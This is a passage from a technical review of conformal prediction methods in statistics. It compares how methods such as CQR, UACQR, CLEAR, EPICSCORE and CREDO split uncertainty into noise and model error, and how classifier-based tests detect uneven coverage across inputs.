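Coverage is 90% at both widths, so the correlation and HSIC are exactly zero. Yet the intervals contain only 81% of the hard outcomes overall, and on average they are 9% wider than the correct ones. The penalty is already zero, so only the pinball loss still favours the correct widths.

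The worst-region gap does not depend on width, so it could in principle detect such intervals, but the simulation suggests that the search often misses the worst region. Plain quantile regression had 77% coverage overall and 66% in the noisy group, which is defined by a single feature. Despite this 11-point difference, the search found a gap of only 2.2 points. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of even coverage, and the modest increases on the protein and robot arm data are weak evidence of harm.

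Feldman and colleagues also examined the tenth of cases whose intervals the penalty had widened most. On the most recent survey panel, coverage among these cases differed from the average by 13 points under plain quantile regression and by 2 points with the penalty. This suggests that the penalty widened the intervals that needed it, but selecting cases by how much their intervals widened biases the comparison in the penalty's favour. If the plain network's widths are noisy, intervals that were too narrow by chance are more likely to be among those that widened most. When the researchers instead described these cases by a few features and checked everyone who matched the description, the gap on that panel shrank less, from 6.0 to 3.7 points. On the robot arm and naval data, the result got slightly worse.

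### Later work on the trade-off

Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, say that narrow intervals and even coverage typically conflict. Their method requires only that the right share of outcomes fall inside the interval, not that equal shares fall above and below it. This can shorten intervals for skewed outcomes. On simulated skewed noise, their 80% intervals were 7% narrower than those from ordinary quantile regression, with about the same coverage.

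They then combined this method with the correlation penalty. On the robot arm data, orthogonal quantile regression still covered too few outcomes with its narrow intervals and too many with its wide ones, as happens when widths are noisy. The combination had roughly even coverage at all widths, but its intervals were wider than they needed to be for average coverage alone. On eight of nine benchmark datasets, it had both lower correlation and lower HSIC than orthogonal quantile regression. Those results show that it is better at making coverage independent of width, but both measures would also be zero for the imperfectly separated groups above.

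Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, found a similar trade-off when they measured evenness by checking whether misses were related to any single feature, rather than by using width. Their data were crime rates in American communities, with only 400 training cases and up to 99 features, and the number of times people shared news articles, with only 200 training cases and up to 55 features.

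One of their corrections fits a more extreme quantile than the target, so that estimation error brings coverage back down to the intended level. In simulations this worked with at least ten training cases per feature. With fewer, even the most extreme quantile covered too little, so they also had to shrink the model's coefficients. On the real data, the version with shrinkage and a similar one that adds a constant had correct average coverage and the shortest intervals. However, shrinkage biases the fitted quantiles, and misses were more strongly related to the features than under a third correction. That third correction had the most even coverage but longer intervals. An earlier randomised method had almost equally even coverage, but with many features its intervals were up to twice as long as the shortest ones.

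## Conformal intervals that widen where data are scarce

On the medical survey data, the conformal correction brought average coverage to 90% by adding the same extra width to every person's interval, regardless of how many similar people were in the training data. Several newer methods keep the guarantee of average coverage but are designed to widen intervals more where training data are scarce.

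### Why one threshold mixes noise and model error

Basic split conformal prediction gives every interval the same half-width, a quantile of the absolute errors on held-out cases, pooled over all inputs x. Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, write each absolute error as |ε + δ(x)|, where ε is the noise in the outcome and δ(x) is the model's error at x. The forecaster sees only the sum, so the half-width can be large because outcomes are noisy, because the model is poor, or both.

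For example, suppose one forecaster has a perfect model and faces normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. Another faces normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 and has a model whose error varies from place to place, also normally, with a standard deviation of 4. Since 9 + 16 = 25, the held-out errors have the same distribution for both, so both use a 90% half-width of 8.22. The first forecaster's intervals cover 90% of outcomes everywhere. The second's cover 99% where the model is right and 53% where it is off by 8.

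Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, considers a similar case, in which the outcome depends on two features but the model uses only one. He derives the exact distribution of the absolute errors and notes that many other combinations of noise and model error would produce the same distribution. Without further information, the errors therefore can't be separated into noise and model error.

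A common refinement is to divide each held-out error by an estimate of the noise level σ(x), take the 90% quantile of the ratios, and multiply it by σ(x) for each new case. If the model has no error and the noise has the same shape everywhere, this gives the right width at every x. If the model's error is constant, the method is only approximately right, though Sale and colleagues argue that it works in this case too. Dividing by σ(x) turns a constant error δ into δ/σ(x), which is larger where there is less noise. With an error of 1 and noise levels of 1 and 3, coverage is about 84% in the low-noise group and 94% in the high-noise group, as found earlier for a constant error in the mean.

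### What no method can guarantee

When features are continuous, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' version of the theorem, a method with conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible distribution must produce intervals that, at any given x, contain any given value y with probability at least 1 − α. If outcomes can be any number, these intervals have infinite expected length.

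A finite dataset can't rule out a sudden jump. For any x and any value y, however absurd, we can change the distribution so that all outcomes in a tiny neighbourhood of x equal y. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the training data will almost certainly contain no case from it. The guarantee applies to the changed distribution too, so the interval at x has to contain y at least 90% of the time. Since the training data would almost certainly look the same under either distribution, the interval has to contain y about as often under the original one.

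Slightly weakening the conditional coverage requirement doesn't help much. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* considers coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least some minimum share of the population. Using 99% intervals for everyone gives 90% coverage in every group of at least 10%, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a tenth of it. The paper proves that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution. With normal noise, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% ones.

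A method can still guarantee coverage for a limited class of groups chosen in advance, such as patients within some distance of the new patient. If the distribution changes smoothly with x, coverage at each x can approach 90% as the sample size grows. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, contrast this with the textbook regression interval, whose exact coverage at every x depends on its assumed model.

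The epistemic part alone is no easier to bound. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the true mean or median at x. Any claim about how wrong a model could be in a region without data therefore rests on an assumption, such as smoothness or a prior distribution. The methods below guarantee only marginal coverage, and they use different assumptions to decide how interval width varies with x.

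### Conformalized quantile regression and its slack

The correction used on the survey data is known as conformalized quantile regression, or CQR. If t is the extra width at each end, called the slack, the interval is

[lower quantile at x − t, upper quantile at x + t]

The slack is positive if the fitted quantiles cover too little and negative if they cover too much. A variant called CQR-r makes the slack proportional to the width of the fitted interval, but in its inventors' tests it produced intervals no shorter on average than those of CQR.

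Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, suspect that CQR-r adjusts its slack to the wrong kind of uncertainty. The fitted quantiles already allow for noise but not for their own estimation error, so the slack should be largest where that error is largest. If a poorly represented group in a medical study has a narrower range of outcomes than a well-represented one, for instance, CQR-r gives it less slack, even though it needs more because its quantiles are estimated from less data.

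For example, suppose 90% of patients belong to a large group with noise of standard deviation 3, for which the fitted quantiles are exactly right. The other 10% have noise of standard deviation 1, but the training data include so few of them that the centre of their interval is off by a normal error, also with standard deviation 1. Average coverage is 88.5% before correction, and each correction below raises it to 90%.

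| Slack | Coverage, large group | Coverage, small group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% |
| Same for everyone (CQR) | 91% | 80% |
| Proportional to width (CQR-r) | 91% | 77% |
| Proportional to estimation error | 90% | 90% |

Slack proportional to width was the right correction in the weather example, where the spread was too small by the same factor on calm and unsettled days. But it does little for a group whose intervals are too narrow because the model was trained on few examples from it.

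The estimation error is unknown, so Rossellini and colleagues estimate it from disagreement among fitted models. They fit the quantiles many times, for example to random resamples of the training data. Their method UACQR-S multiplies the slack at each x by the standard deviation of the fitted quantiles there. UACQR-P sorts the fitted quantiles at each x and picks one by rank for each end of the interval, for example the 80th smallest of 100 upper quantiles and the 80th largest of 100 lower quantiles. Both methods choose the multiplier or rank using held-out data, so they keep the guarantee of average coverage.

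They first tried the methods on simulated data in which estimation error falls as noise rises. Near x = 0 the data have almost no noise, but observations are few and the true curve oscillates very fast. Near x = 1 there is more noise and plenty of data. In 150 trials with 100 observations each, CQR and CQR-r covered far too few outcomes near zero and too many elsewhere. Both UACQR methods stayed close to 90% coverage throughout, because their intervals were wide enough to make up for not following the oscillations. The researchers deliberately chose settings under which the neural network overfitted, which left a large shortfall for the slack to correct.

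"Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression" compared interval scores on nine real datasets, because true conditional coverage is unknown for real data. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, so lower is better. UACQR-P had the best average score on seven datasets, by margins of up to about 8%. UACQR-S hardly differed from CQR. The fitted quantiles often had close to 90% coverage already, so there was little conformal adjustment to distribute across inputs.

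### CLEAR: weighting the two parts

UACQR can change only the slack, because it takes the distance between the fitted quantiles as given. CLEAR, the method of Azizi and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives both parts an adjustable weight:

half-width at x = γ₁ × aleatoric part + γ₂ × epistemic part

The method computes the epistemic and aleatoric parts separately for the upper and lower sides, so the interval need not be symmetric. For the epistemic part, it refits the best of several candidate models to 100 resamples of the training data. The prediction is the median of the 100 models' outputs, and the epistemic part is the distance from this median to the outer quantiles of those outputs. For the aleatoric part, the method fits quantiles to the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. A quantile model that is too rigid can badly distort the noise estimate when fitted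 to the outcomes themselves, but when fitted to residuals it can at worst make the noise look constant.

CLEAR chooses the weights by trying more than 4,000 values of the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁, from 0 to 100. For each ratio, it finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the intended coverage on held-out data, then keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. The main experiments use the same held-out data for both steps, which weakens the coverage guarantee, so the researchers also ran versions with separate data for each step.

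Adding the two parts is a simplification, since variances add but widths do not. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 4 everywhere and that of the estimation error is 0, 3 or 8, depending on the region. The correct total standard deviations are 4, 5 and 8.9. A sum that gives the noise a weight of 1 and the estimation error a weight of 1/3 yields 4, 5 and 6.7, so coverage would be right in the first two regions but only 78% in the third. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is a specific structural choice and say they prefer it for its simplicity and stability.

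They tested CLEAR on simulated data with 5,000 cases clustered around a centre, measuring coverage at increasing distances from it. With one feature and constant noise, intervals from the aleatoric part alone covered well where data were plentiful but too little far from the centre. Intervals from the epistemic part alone covered slightly too little near the centre and became much too wide further out. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to the target at all distances, and results were similar with varying noise and with up to 20 features.

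Scaling intervals by the epistemic part alone can make them far too wide where data are scarce. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimation error has one of 0.1 near the centre, 90% coverage there requires multiplying the estimation error by about 16.5. Further out, where the estimation error is 1, the same multiplier gives a half-width of 16.5, although 2.33 would be enough.

On 17 real datasets, 95% intervals from quantile regression alone were on average 28.3% wider than CLEAR's, and those from the ensemble alone were 17.5% wider. Quantile regression fitted to the residuals produced intervals only 3% wider than CLEAR's, so most of the reduction in width relative to ordinary quantile regression came from using residuals, not from adding an epistemic part. The epistemic part had a larger effect on the pinball loss, which was 9.4% higher without it, as one would expect if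 it mainly moved width to the cases that needed it. CLEAR also clearly beat both UACQR methods on 14 of the 17 datasets, though its use of residuals may explain part of the difference.

In a case study of house prices in Ames, Iowa, Azizi and colleagues removed features to increase the noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and removed training data to increase the estimation error (epistemic uncertainty).

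| Data used | Ratio λ | Weight γ₁ of the aleatoric part | Epistemic width divided by aleatoric width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| All 80 features | 14.45 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| All features, half the data | 17.97 | 0.09 | 14 |
| All features, a fifth of the data | 100 | 0.01 | 250 |

CLEAR's intervals averaged about $95,000 in width with two features and $56,000 with all 80, with nearly the same coverage. As expected, using fewer features increased the aleatoric share, and using fewer data increased the epistemic share.

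But the sizes are hard to believe. Deleting training data doesn't change how much prices vary among houses with the same 80 features. Noise accounts for about 11% of the width, or roughly $6,400, with all the data, but only 0.4% with a fifth of it. If the noise part were still $6,400, the intervals would have to be about $1.6 million wide. The epistemic estimate was probably covering noise too, because models fitted to noisy outcomes disagree more. The ratio of 100 is also the largest that the search allowed. The weights show which estimate was more useful for setting the width, not necessarily which uncertainty was larger.

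### Modelling the errors or the plausible distributions

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPICSCORE, which fits a Bayesian model to the errors on held-out cases to predict how large the error will be at each x. Where there are few held-out cases, many error distributions are plausible, and averaging over them gives a more spread-out predicted distribution. The interval's half-width at x is a quantile of that distribution. A second set of held-out cases determines which quantile to use, so average coverage is still guaranteed.

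The paper's illustration has almost no training data for x between 7 and 8. Basic split conformal prediction gives narrow intervals across this gap, while EPICSCORE's intervals widen. With quantile regression as the starting point, EPICSCORE had a better interval score than every competitor on seven of 13 real datasets. However, EPICSCORE also needs data for a second model, and the experiments used as many cases for calibration as for training.

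EPICSCORE doesn't separate noise from model error, because the errors it learns from already contain both. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a set of plausible distributions. It draws many versions of a Bayesian neural network, each of which gives its own 90% interval at x. It then discards the most extreme endpoints and takes the range spanned by the rest, called the envelope. An adaptive version discards fewer endpoints where the nearest training cases are far away. Finally, CREDO adds a constant slack to both ends, as CQR does.

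The final interval's width then has three parts. Suppose three plausible models give the intervals 8 to 18, 10 to 20 and 12 to 22, nothing is discarded, and the slack is 0.5.

| Part | How CREDO computes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric baseline | average width of the plausible intervals | 10 |
| Epistemic contribution | width of the envelope minus the baseline | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Calibration slack | twice the constant added at each end | 1 |
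| Total | | 15 |

The slack corrects whatever the models got wrong on average, whether they underestimated the noise or the epistemic uncertainty, so it can't be assigned to either kind of uncertainty. If the envelopes are too wide on average, the slack is negative and narrows every interval by the same amount. A large slack therefore suggests that the other two figures are unreliable.

The adaptive version of CREDO had the best interval score, or tied for it, on nine of 12 datasets. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, CQR's intervals were on average 17% narrower for outliers (cases with unusual features) than for ordinary cases, while adaptive CREDO's were 15% wider. On three larger datasets, CREDO widened its intervals for outliers slightly less than CQR did. Wider intervals for outliers aren't always better, since unusual cases don't always have larger errors, but in most comparisons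 CREDO's coverage of outliers was also closer to 90%.

UACQR-P did less well in these experiments than in its inventors' tests. In the EPICSCORE comparison, where all methods used a different kind of quantile model, Cabezas and colleagues found that it had a worse interval score than plain CQR on all 13 datasets. In the CREDO comparison, it was worse on nine of 12. UACQR-S did better than CQR on nine of the 13 datasets in the EPICSCORE comparison. Whether slack based on disagreement helps seems to depend a great deal on the underlying model and on how the method uses the disagreement.

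### Does disagreement find the places that need widening?

Most of these methods assume that models disagree where they are likely to be wrong. This assumption is reasonable when the error comes from too little data, because a model that depends heavily on a few observations will change when a resample leaves some of them out. It fails when all the models make the same mistake.

Disagreement between resampled fits can badly understate the error, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve. With 1,000 observations, lines fitted to different resamples would typically differ by about 0.09 at the ends of the range, where all of them are about 2 too low. UACQR-S would not help either. The fitted quantiles already contain 90% of outcomes on average, so the calibrated slack would be close to zero, even after it is multiplied by the disagreement. Rossellini and colleagues therefore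 recommend their methods for flexible models with high variance and low bias.

Flexible models can also make similar predictions outside the range of the training data, even though no data there support them. Cabezas and colleagues note that models built from decision trees tend to make flat predictions beyond that range. A hundred such models may agree closely far from any observation because each extends its prediction from the edge of the data. This is one reason CREDO's adaptive version measures the distance to the nearest training cases directly instead of inferring it from disagreement among models.

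Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, trained and calibrated a neural network on a simple repeating wave, then tested it on a wave with two new components. None of the intervals based on quantile regression reached valid coverage. The fitted quantiles described the noise in the original data, and the conformal correction was also based on errors on the original data. Monte Carlo dropout did better because its predictions varied more on the new wave, so intervals scaled to that variation widened and covered more outcomes.

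When the uncertainty came from noise that varied along the wave, quantile regression instead produced the most efficient intervals. Dropout-based intervals also varied in width, but their width depended on the network's sensitivity rather than on the noise. On one real series of weekly data, dropout gave a misleading signal and the adjusted intervals covered too few outcomes. On pedestrian counts, where the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic, no combination of method and score fully restored coverage. Schweizer and colleagues describe the changed wave as an extreme stress test, so it is better evidence that quantile regression can fail under a shift than that dropout is reliable.

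Held-out errors can reveal some bias that disagreement between fitted models misses. If the line is 2 too low at the ends, the held-out cases there will have large errors even though all the fitted lines agree. EPICSCORE would widen the intervals at the ends. CLEAR could too if its model of the residuals is flexible enough, although it would count the bias as noise. In a region with no held-out cases, the width depends on how the model extrapolates or on a rule about distance, and the data can't show whether either is right. Disagreement is a useful signal for sparse regions, but it is best combined with held-out errors and a check on the distance to the training data.

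### One interval, a warning or a set of distributions

The simplest way to show users separate estimates of noise and model error is one interval that includes both. When the model is uncertain, only an interval of this kind can contain 90% of outcomes, and anyone who records the outcomes can check whether it does. Many decisions also need such an interval. Dewolf gives the example of a dyke that can withstand waves up to a certain height. Its engineers need to know whether a higher wave is plausible, regardless of whether the uncertainty comes from the sea or from the model.

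The drawback is that a wide interval doesn't show whether more data would narrow it. A doctor might predict that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 0 to 30 points. More data on similar patients would help if the study included very few of them, but not if their responses vary widely. Azizi and colleagues likewise see a use for estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately when choosing which cases to collect next, but say that a prediction should combine the two.

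A system could instead show an interval for the noise alone, with a separate warning when the model is on unfamiliar ground. The doctor would then know that this patient is unlike those in the study, which a wider interval alone would not show. But the interval would contain too few outcomes in the cases where the warning appears. In the small patient group above, it would contain 75% of outcomes, and a reader who overlooked the warning would assume it contained 90%. The warning is also hard to check unless it comes with a stated probability. It is most useful for cases far outside the data, where no method can justify a particular width and a precise-looking interval would mislead.

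A set of plausible distributions gives the most information and can distinguish a fair coin from one of unknown bias. It is also the hardest to read, and its size depends on choices that users never see, such as the prior distribution and how many extreme endpoints to discard. Cabezas and colleagues point out that such sets usually have no coverage guarantee. CREDO gets a guarantee by converting the set into a single interval.

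For most purposes, it is probably best to report the combined interval, with its aleatoric and epistemic parts shown underneath and a warning for cases outside the range of the data. The first line then gives a doctor a range with the stated average coverage, and the parts show whether more data might narrow it. The breakdown needs more caution than the total, because held-out outcomes can show whether 90% of intervals contained the result but not how much of each error was noise. The house-price ratios suggest that a method can set good widths and still divide them badly between the two parts.

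## A classifier test for uneven coverage

Coverage can look uneven across groups in a test set purely by chance, because each group's coverage is estimated from a limited number of cases. If 100 intervals each have a true coverage of 90%, the share that contain their outcomes has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If an analyst sorts 1,000 such intervals by width into ten bins of 100, the lowest coverage in any bin will typically be near 85% and the highest near 94%. A straight line fitted to the ten bins' coverage will typically rise or fall by about 3 points from the narrowest bin to the widest, and one time in twenty by about 6 points or more.

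Larger bins make coverage estimates more precise but hide detail. Comparing the 500 narrower intervals with the 500 wider ones estimates the difference in coverage with a standard error of 1.9 points, but would miss coverage that is low for the narrowest and widest intervals and high in between. Measuring a single bin's coverage with a standard error of 1 point takes 900 cases.

### Grouping by width or by feature

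*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) introduced a standard version of the width test, called size-stratified coverage. It groups predictions by size and looks for the group whose coverage is furthest from the nominal level. For an image classifier, a prediction is a set of possible labels, and its size is the number of labels. The paper reports these results for one 90% method on 20,000 test images:

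| Labels in the set | Images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11,627 | 88% |
| 2 to 3 | 3,687 | 91% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,239 | 91% |
| 7 to 10 | 688 | 93% |
| 11 to 100 | 2,207 | 94% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 552 | 97% |

Chance can't explain this slope, since the standard error is 0.3 percentage points in the first group and 1.3 in the last. A strong penalty on large sets reversed the slope. With the penalty, no set had more than six labels, and coverage fell from 93% for the smallest sets to 83% for sets with four to six labels.

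Very small groups can dominate a measure like this. *C-Adapter* (2024) points out that if a group has only one case and the prediction set misses its outcome, the group's coverage is 90 percentage points below the target. The paper therefore leaves out groups with less than 1/200 of the test cases.

Analysts can also group cases by features such as age or region and report the lowest coverage in any group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the intervals always contain the outcome for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. Only a grouping that separates the two exposes the problem. Using more groups brings the check closer to measuring conditional coverage, but *Colorful Pinball* (2025) notes that it also leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes each estimate less precise.

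### How low the worst group falls by chance

The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually below the true value, so reporting only the worst group makes a method look worse than it is. In *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, Boruah (2026) measured this bias on five datasets, four of them on materials. In each test, Boruah divided the cases into quarters by predicted value and compared the worst quarter's coverage with the method's overall coverage. Boruah then simulated the same comparison for a method with perfectly even coverage and equally large groups.

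The smallest dataset, on the fatigue strength of metals, had 88 test cases in each of 50 random splits, or about 22 per quarter.

| Method | Shortfall of the worst quarter | Expected from chance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 17.7 points | 6.5 | 11.2 |
| Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) | 12.4 points | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| A separate conformal width for each quarter | 9.4 points | 6.1 | 3.3 |

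On the two largest datasets, with over 4,000 test cases, chance accounted for only about 1 point. The correction changed two conclusions that Boruah had drawn from the fatigue data alone. CQR clearly failed on only one of the five datasets, although it had looked like a failure on the fatigue data. A method that scales widths by predicted error had looked successful there but failed on three of the five.

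The method with separate widths had nearly the same coverage in every quarter when averaged over the 50 splits, so its remaining 3.3 points probably come from calibration. Each quarter's width depended on about 22 held-out cases, and with so few cases, chance moves the true coverage by about 6 points. The simulation allowed for chance in the test cases but not in the held-out ones.

The choice of groups mattered even with plenty of data. On 21,263 superconductors, the same method's coverage in the worst quarter was only 0.6 points lower than chance would explain. When Boruah split each quarter in two, coverage in the worst eighth was 8.5 points lower than chance would explain. Coverage was too high in one half of a quarter and too low in the other, so averaging over the whole quarter hid both errors.

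### Worst-slab coverage

An analyst can search for the group with the lowest coverage instead of choosing groups in advance. *Knowing what you know* (2020) proposed worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage in any of the slabs described earlier. The search tries 1,000 random weightings of the features and, for each, looks for the range of the weighted sum with the lowest coverage. A slab usually has to hold a minimum share of the cases, such as 10%.

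Searching so many overlapping groups makes the bias from chance much larger. Braun and colleagues simulated hits and misses independently of the features, so true coverage was the same in every group. The estimated worst-slab coverage was still too low, and it fell further as they added features. In another simulation, even with 50,000 test cases, the estimate was too low for exactly correct intervals.

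*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) removes this bias by choosing the slab on a quarter of the test data and measuring its coverage on the rest. If coverage is even, the result is then right on average whichever slab the search picks, which prevents false alarms. But splitting the data does not make the search better at finding real problems, and it may still pick the wrong slab, as it did in the quantile regression simulation.

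### Predicting which intervals will miss

Braun and colleagues replace the search with a prediction task. They label each test case 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and train a classifier to predict the label from the features. If coverage is 90% everywhere, the features don't help predict which intervals will miss, and no classifier can do better on average than predicting 90% for every case, so coverage must be uneven if a classifier does better.

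They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. For a classifier h, it is

ERT(h) = average loss of predicting 1 − α for every case − average loss of predicting h(x)

The loss can be the squared difference between the prediction and the label, which gives the L2 version. Write p(x) for the true coverage at x. The randomness of individual hits and misses adds the same amount to both losses and cancels, which leaves

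L2-ERT(h) = average of (1 − α − p(x))² − average of (h(x) − p(x))²

The first term is the true unevenness, measured as the average squared deviation from the target. The second is the classifier's error, which can't be negative. So apart from chance in the test data, the result never exceeds the true unevenness, and matches it only if the classifier predicts coverage perfectly.

The L1 version estimates the average absolute deviation of coverage from the target, so the classifier only has to predict whether coverage is above or below it. Where it predicts above, each case scores its label minus 0.9, which is 0.1 if the interval contains the outcome and −0.9 if it doesn't. Where it predicts below, the signs are reversed. The average score is again a lower bound, because wherever the classifier predicts the wrong side, the deviation is subtracted instead of added.

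For example, suppose a 90% method covers 100% of outcomes in one group and 80% in another of equal size. This is what the ±3.85 interval does in the population of easy and hard cases. A classifier that knows both coverages has these squared losses:

| | Predicting 0.9 | Predicting the true coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 100% coverage | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Group with 80% coverage | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
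| Average | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The L2 value is 0.01, and its square root, 0.10, is the typical deviation. For the L1 value, every case in the first group scores 0.1. In the second group, hits score −0.1 and misses score 0.9, which averages 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10. The L1 value is therefore also 0.10. Both results match the actual deviation, since each group is 10 points from the target.

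The classifier does not have to be perfect. If it assigns a quarter of the cases to the wrong group, the L1 value falls to 0.05 and the problem is still detectable, whereas the L2 value falls to zero. This is one reason Braun and colleagues recommend the L1 version as the default.

The test has to score the classifier on cases it was not trained on, because a classifier that memorised every hit and miss would produce an L1 value of 0.18 even for perfect intervals. Braun and colleagues therefore use cross-validation. They divide the test cases into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until every case has a score. Chance can then make the result slightly negative, and *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) recommends reading such values as zero. With 1,500 test cases, the standard error of the L1 value is roughly 0.008, so a value of 0.01 would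 be weak evidence of uneven coverage.

The total also splits into parts for coverage above and below the target. When Braun and colleagues compared exactly correct 90% intervals with an 80% target, the first part was about 0.10 and the second was about zero, as expected.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, train a similar classifier but directly average the distance between its predictions and the target. This makes it easy to see where coverage is low, but the average is not a lower bound. If coverage is exactly 90% everywhere and the predictions scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average is about 0.024 instead of zero. To reduce such errors, they recalibrate the predictions and average over five random splits.

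### How well it detects uneven coverage

Braun and colleagues first illustrate the test with one feature, x, between −1 and 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 + |x| + x², so it is five times as large at the ends as in the middle. For constant-width conformal intervals, the L1 value was 0.0757 and the L2 value was 0.0073. If the fitted curve was accurate, the true average deviation was about 0.094, so the L1 value was about four-fifths of the true one. For CQR intervals, the L1 and L2 values fell to 0.0148 and −0.00002.

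They then added seven features that had no effect on the outcome and compared several measures on 1,500 test cases. The clusters in the table are groups of cases with similar features.

| Measure | Ideal value | Constant-width intervals | Correct intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 value | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L2 value | 0 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Average deviation across clusters | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
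| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 0.90 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Correlation of width and coverage | 0 | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The true L1 value for the constant-width intervals was 0.098. Only the two ERT values clearly separate the good intervals from the bad ones. Clustering fails because it measures similarity across all eight features, so most clusters mix cases from the middle and the ends of the one feature that matters. Even with 5,000 test cases, it gave nearly the same result for both kinds of interval.

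The classifier also handled a harder pattern, in which the noise tripled in ten narrow strips that together made up a fifth of the range. With 3,000 test cases, it tracked the drops in coverage, which the clusters missed.

The true unevenness of coverage is unknown for real data, but each classifier gives a lower bound on it, so a higher value generally means a better classifier. Braun and colleagues compared seven classifiers on constant-width intervals for eight real datasets. The next table gives four of the results, each as a share of the highest value that any classifier reached on the same dataset with any number of test cases.

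| Classifier | Share of highest L1 value | Share of highest L2 value | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL, a neural network pretrained on tables | 73% | 54% | 16.0 (on a GPU) |
| LightGBM, a set of decision trees built in sequence | 69% | 46% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67% | 37% | 4.4 |
| Average coverage within clusters | 34% | 11% | 0.2 |

LightGBM is the suggested default because it is nearly as good as the best classifier and much faster. Which modern classifier you use matters less than using one instead of clusters, at least for the L1 value.

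### Which methods came out most even

Braun and colleagues also used the test to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 real datasets, six of which had a single outcome to predict. Averaged over those six, the L1 value was 0.072 for constant-width intervals, 0.054 for CQR and 0.028 for intervals scaled by an estimate of the noise. The scaled intervals were the most even overall and about as wide on average as the constant-width ones. They had the lowest L1 value on three of the six datasets but ranked eighth on a fourth, the sulfur dataset.

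On the six datasets with several outcomes, a method that builds its region from balls around simulated outcomes had the lowest average, 0.047. Constant-size regions averaged 0.070. Braun and colleagues observe that more even coverage often requires larger regions. For example, one of the single-outcome methods with more even coverage had intervals about 28% wider than the constant-width ones.

Boruah's results instead favour CQR. On the two largest datasets in that study, CQR was within 1 point of what chance would explain, while intervals scaled by predicted error were 3 to 6 points below that level. The two studies used different data and models, and Boruah grouped cases only by predicted value, so neither ranking establishes which method generally has more even coverage. A method can also rank well on ERT if its uneven coverage is hard for the classifier to find, because each ERT value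 is a lower bound.

### What the test can miss

A value near zero may mean that the classifier was too weak to detect uneven coverage. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* uses logistic regression, so it limits its conclusions to patterns that logistic regression can represent. In the eight-feature simulation, constant-width intervals cover too much in the middle of the first feature's range and too little at both ends. A logistic regression on the raw features can only predict coverage that rises or falls steadily, so even with unlimited data it would predict 90% everywhere and give a value of zero. Stronger classifiers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Zhou and colleagues warn that learning how coverage varies can be as hard as learning the whole distribution of outcomes given the features.

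The classifier also can't use unrecorded features, so the ±3.85 interval gets a value of zero if no recorded feature separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

Because the test averages over all cases, it gives little weight to small groups. If the intervals never contain the outcome for 1% of patients, that adds only 0.009 to the L1 value, about as much as chance does with 1,500 cases. When a particular small group matters, it is better to measure its coverage directly, with enough cases.

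A positive L1 value doesn't necessarily mean that coverage is uneven. If bad luck in calibration leaves coverage at 87% everywhere, the L1 value is still 0.03. Boruah avoids this problem by comparing each group's coverage with the method's own overall coverage. The worst-region gap of Feldman and colleagues also uses the method's overall coverage as its baseline, so a method can't improve its score just by widening every interval.

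When coverage really is uneven, the classifier's predictions show where it is low but, like sorting by width, don't identify the cause. Repeating the test on models trained with more data can help find the cause, as in the growing-sample test. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the coverage of constant-width conformal intervals at each x approaches a fixed level as the data grow, though that level is not necessarily 90%.

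### Errors that offset each other

Most published comparisons still report only overall coverage on a test set. Sluijterman and colleagues object that this average hides offsetting errors. Intervals that are too wide can balance ones that are too narrow, as in the earlier examples, and an overestimate of the noise can make up for an underestimate of the model's error, or the reverse. They add that overall coverage is easy to get right by tuning. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, the analyst can raise the noise-level setting until enough outcomes fall inside the intervals.

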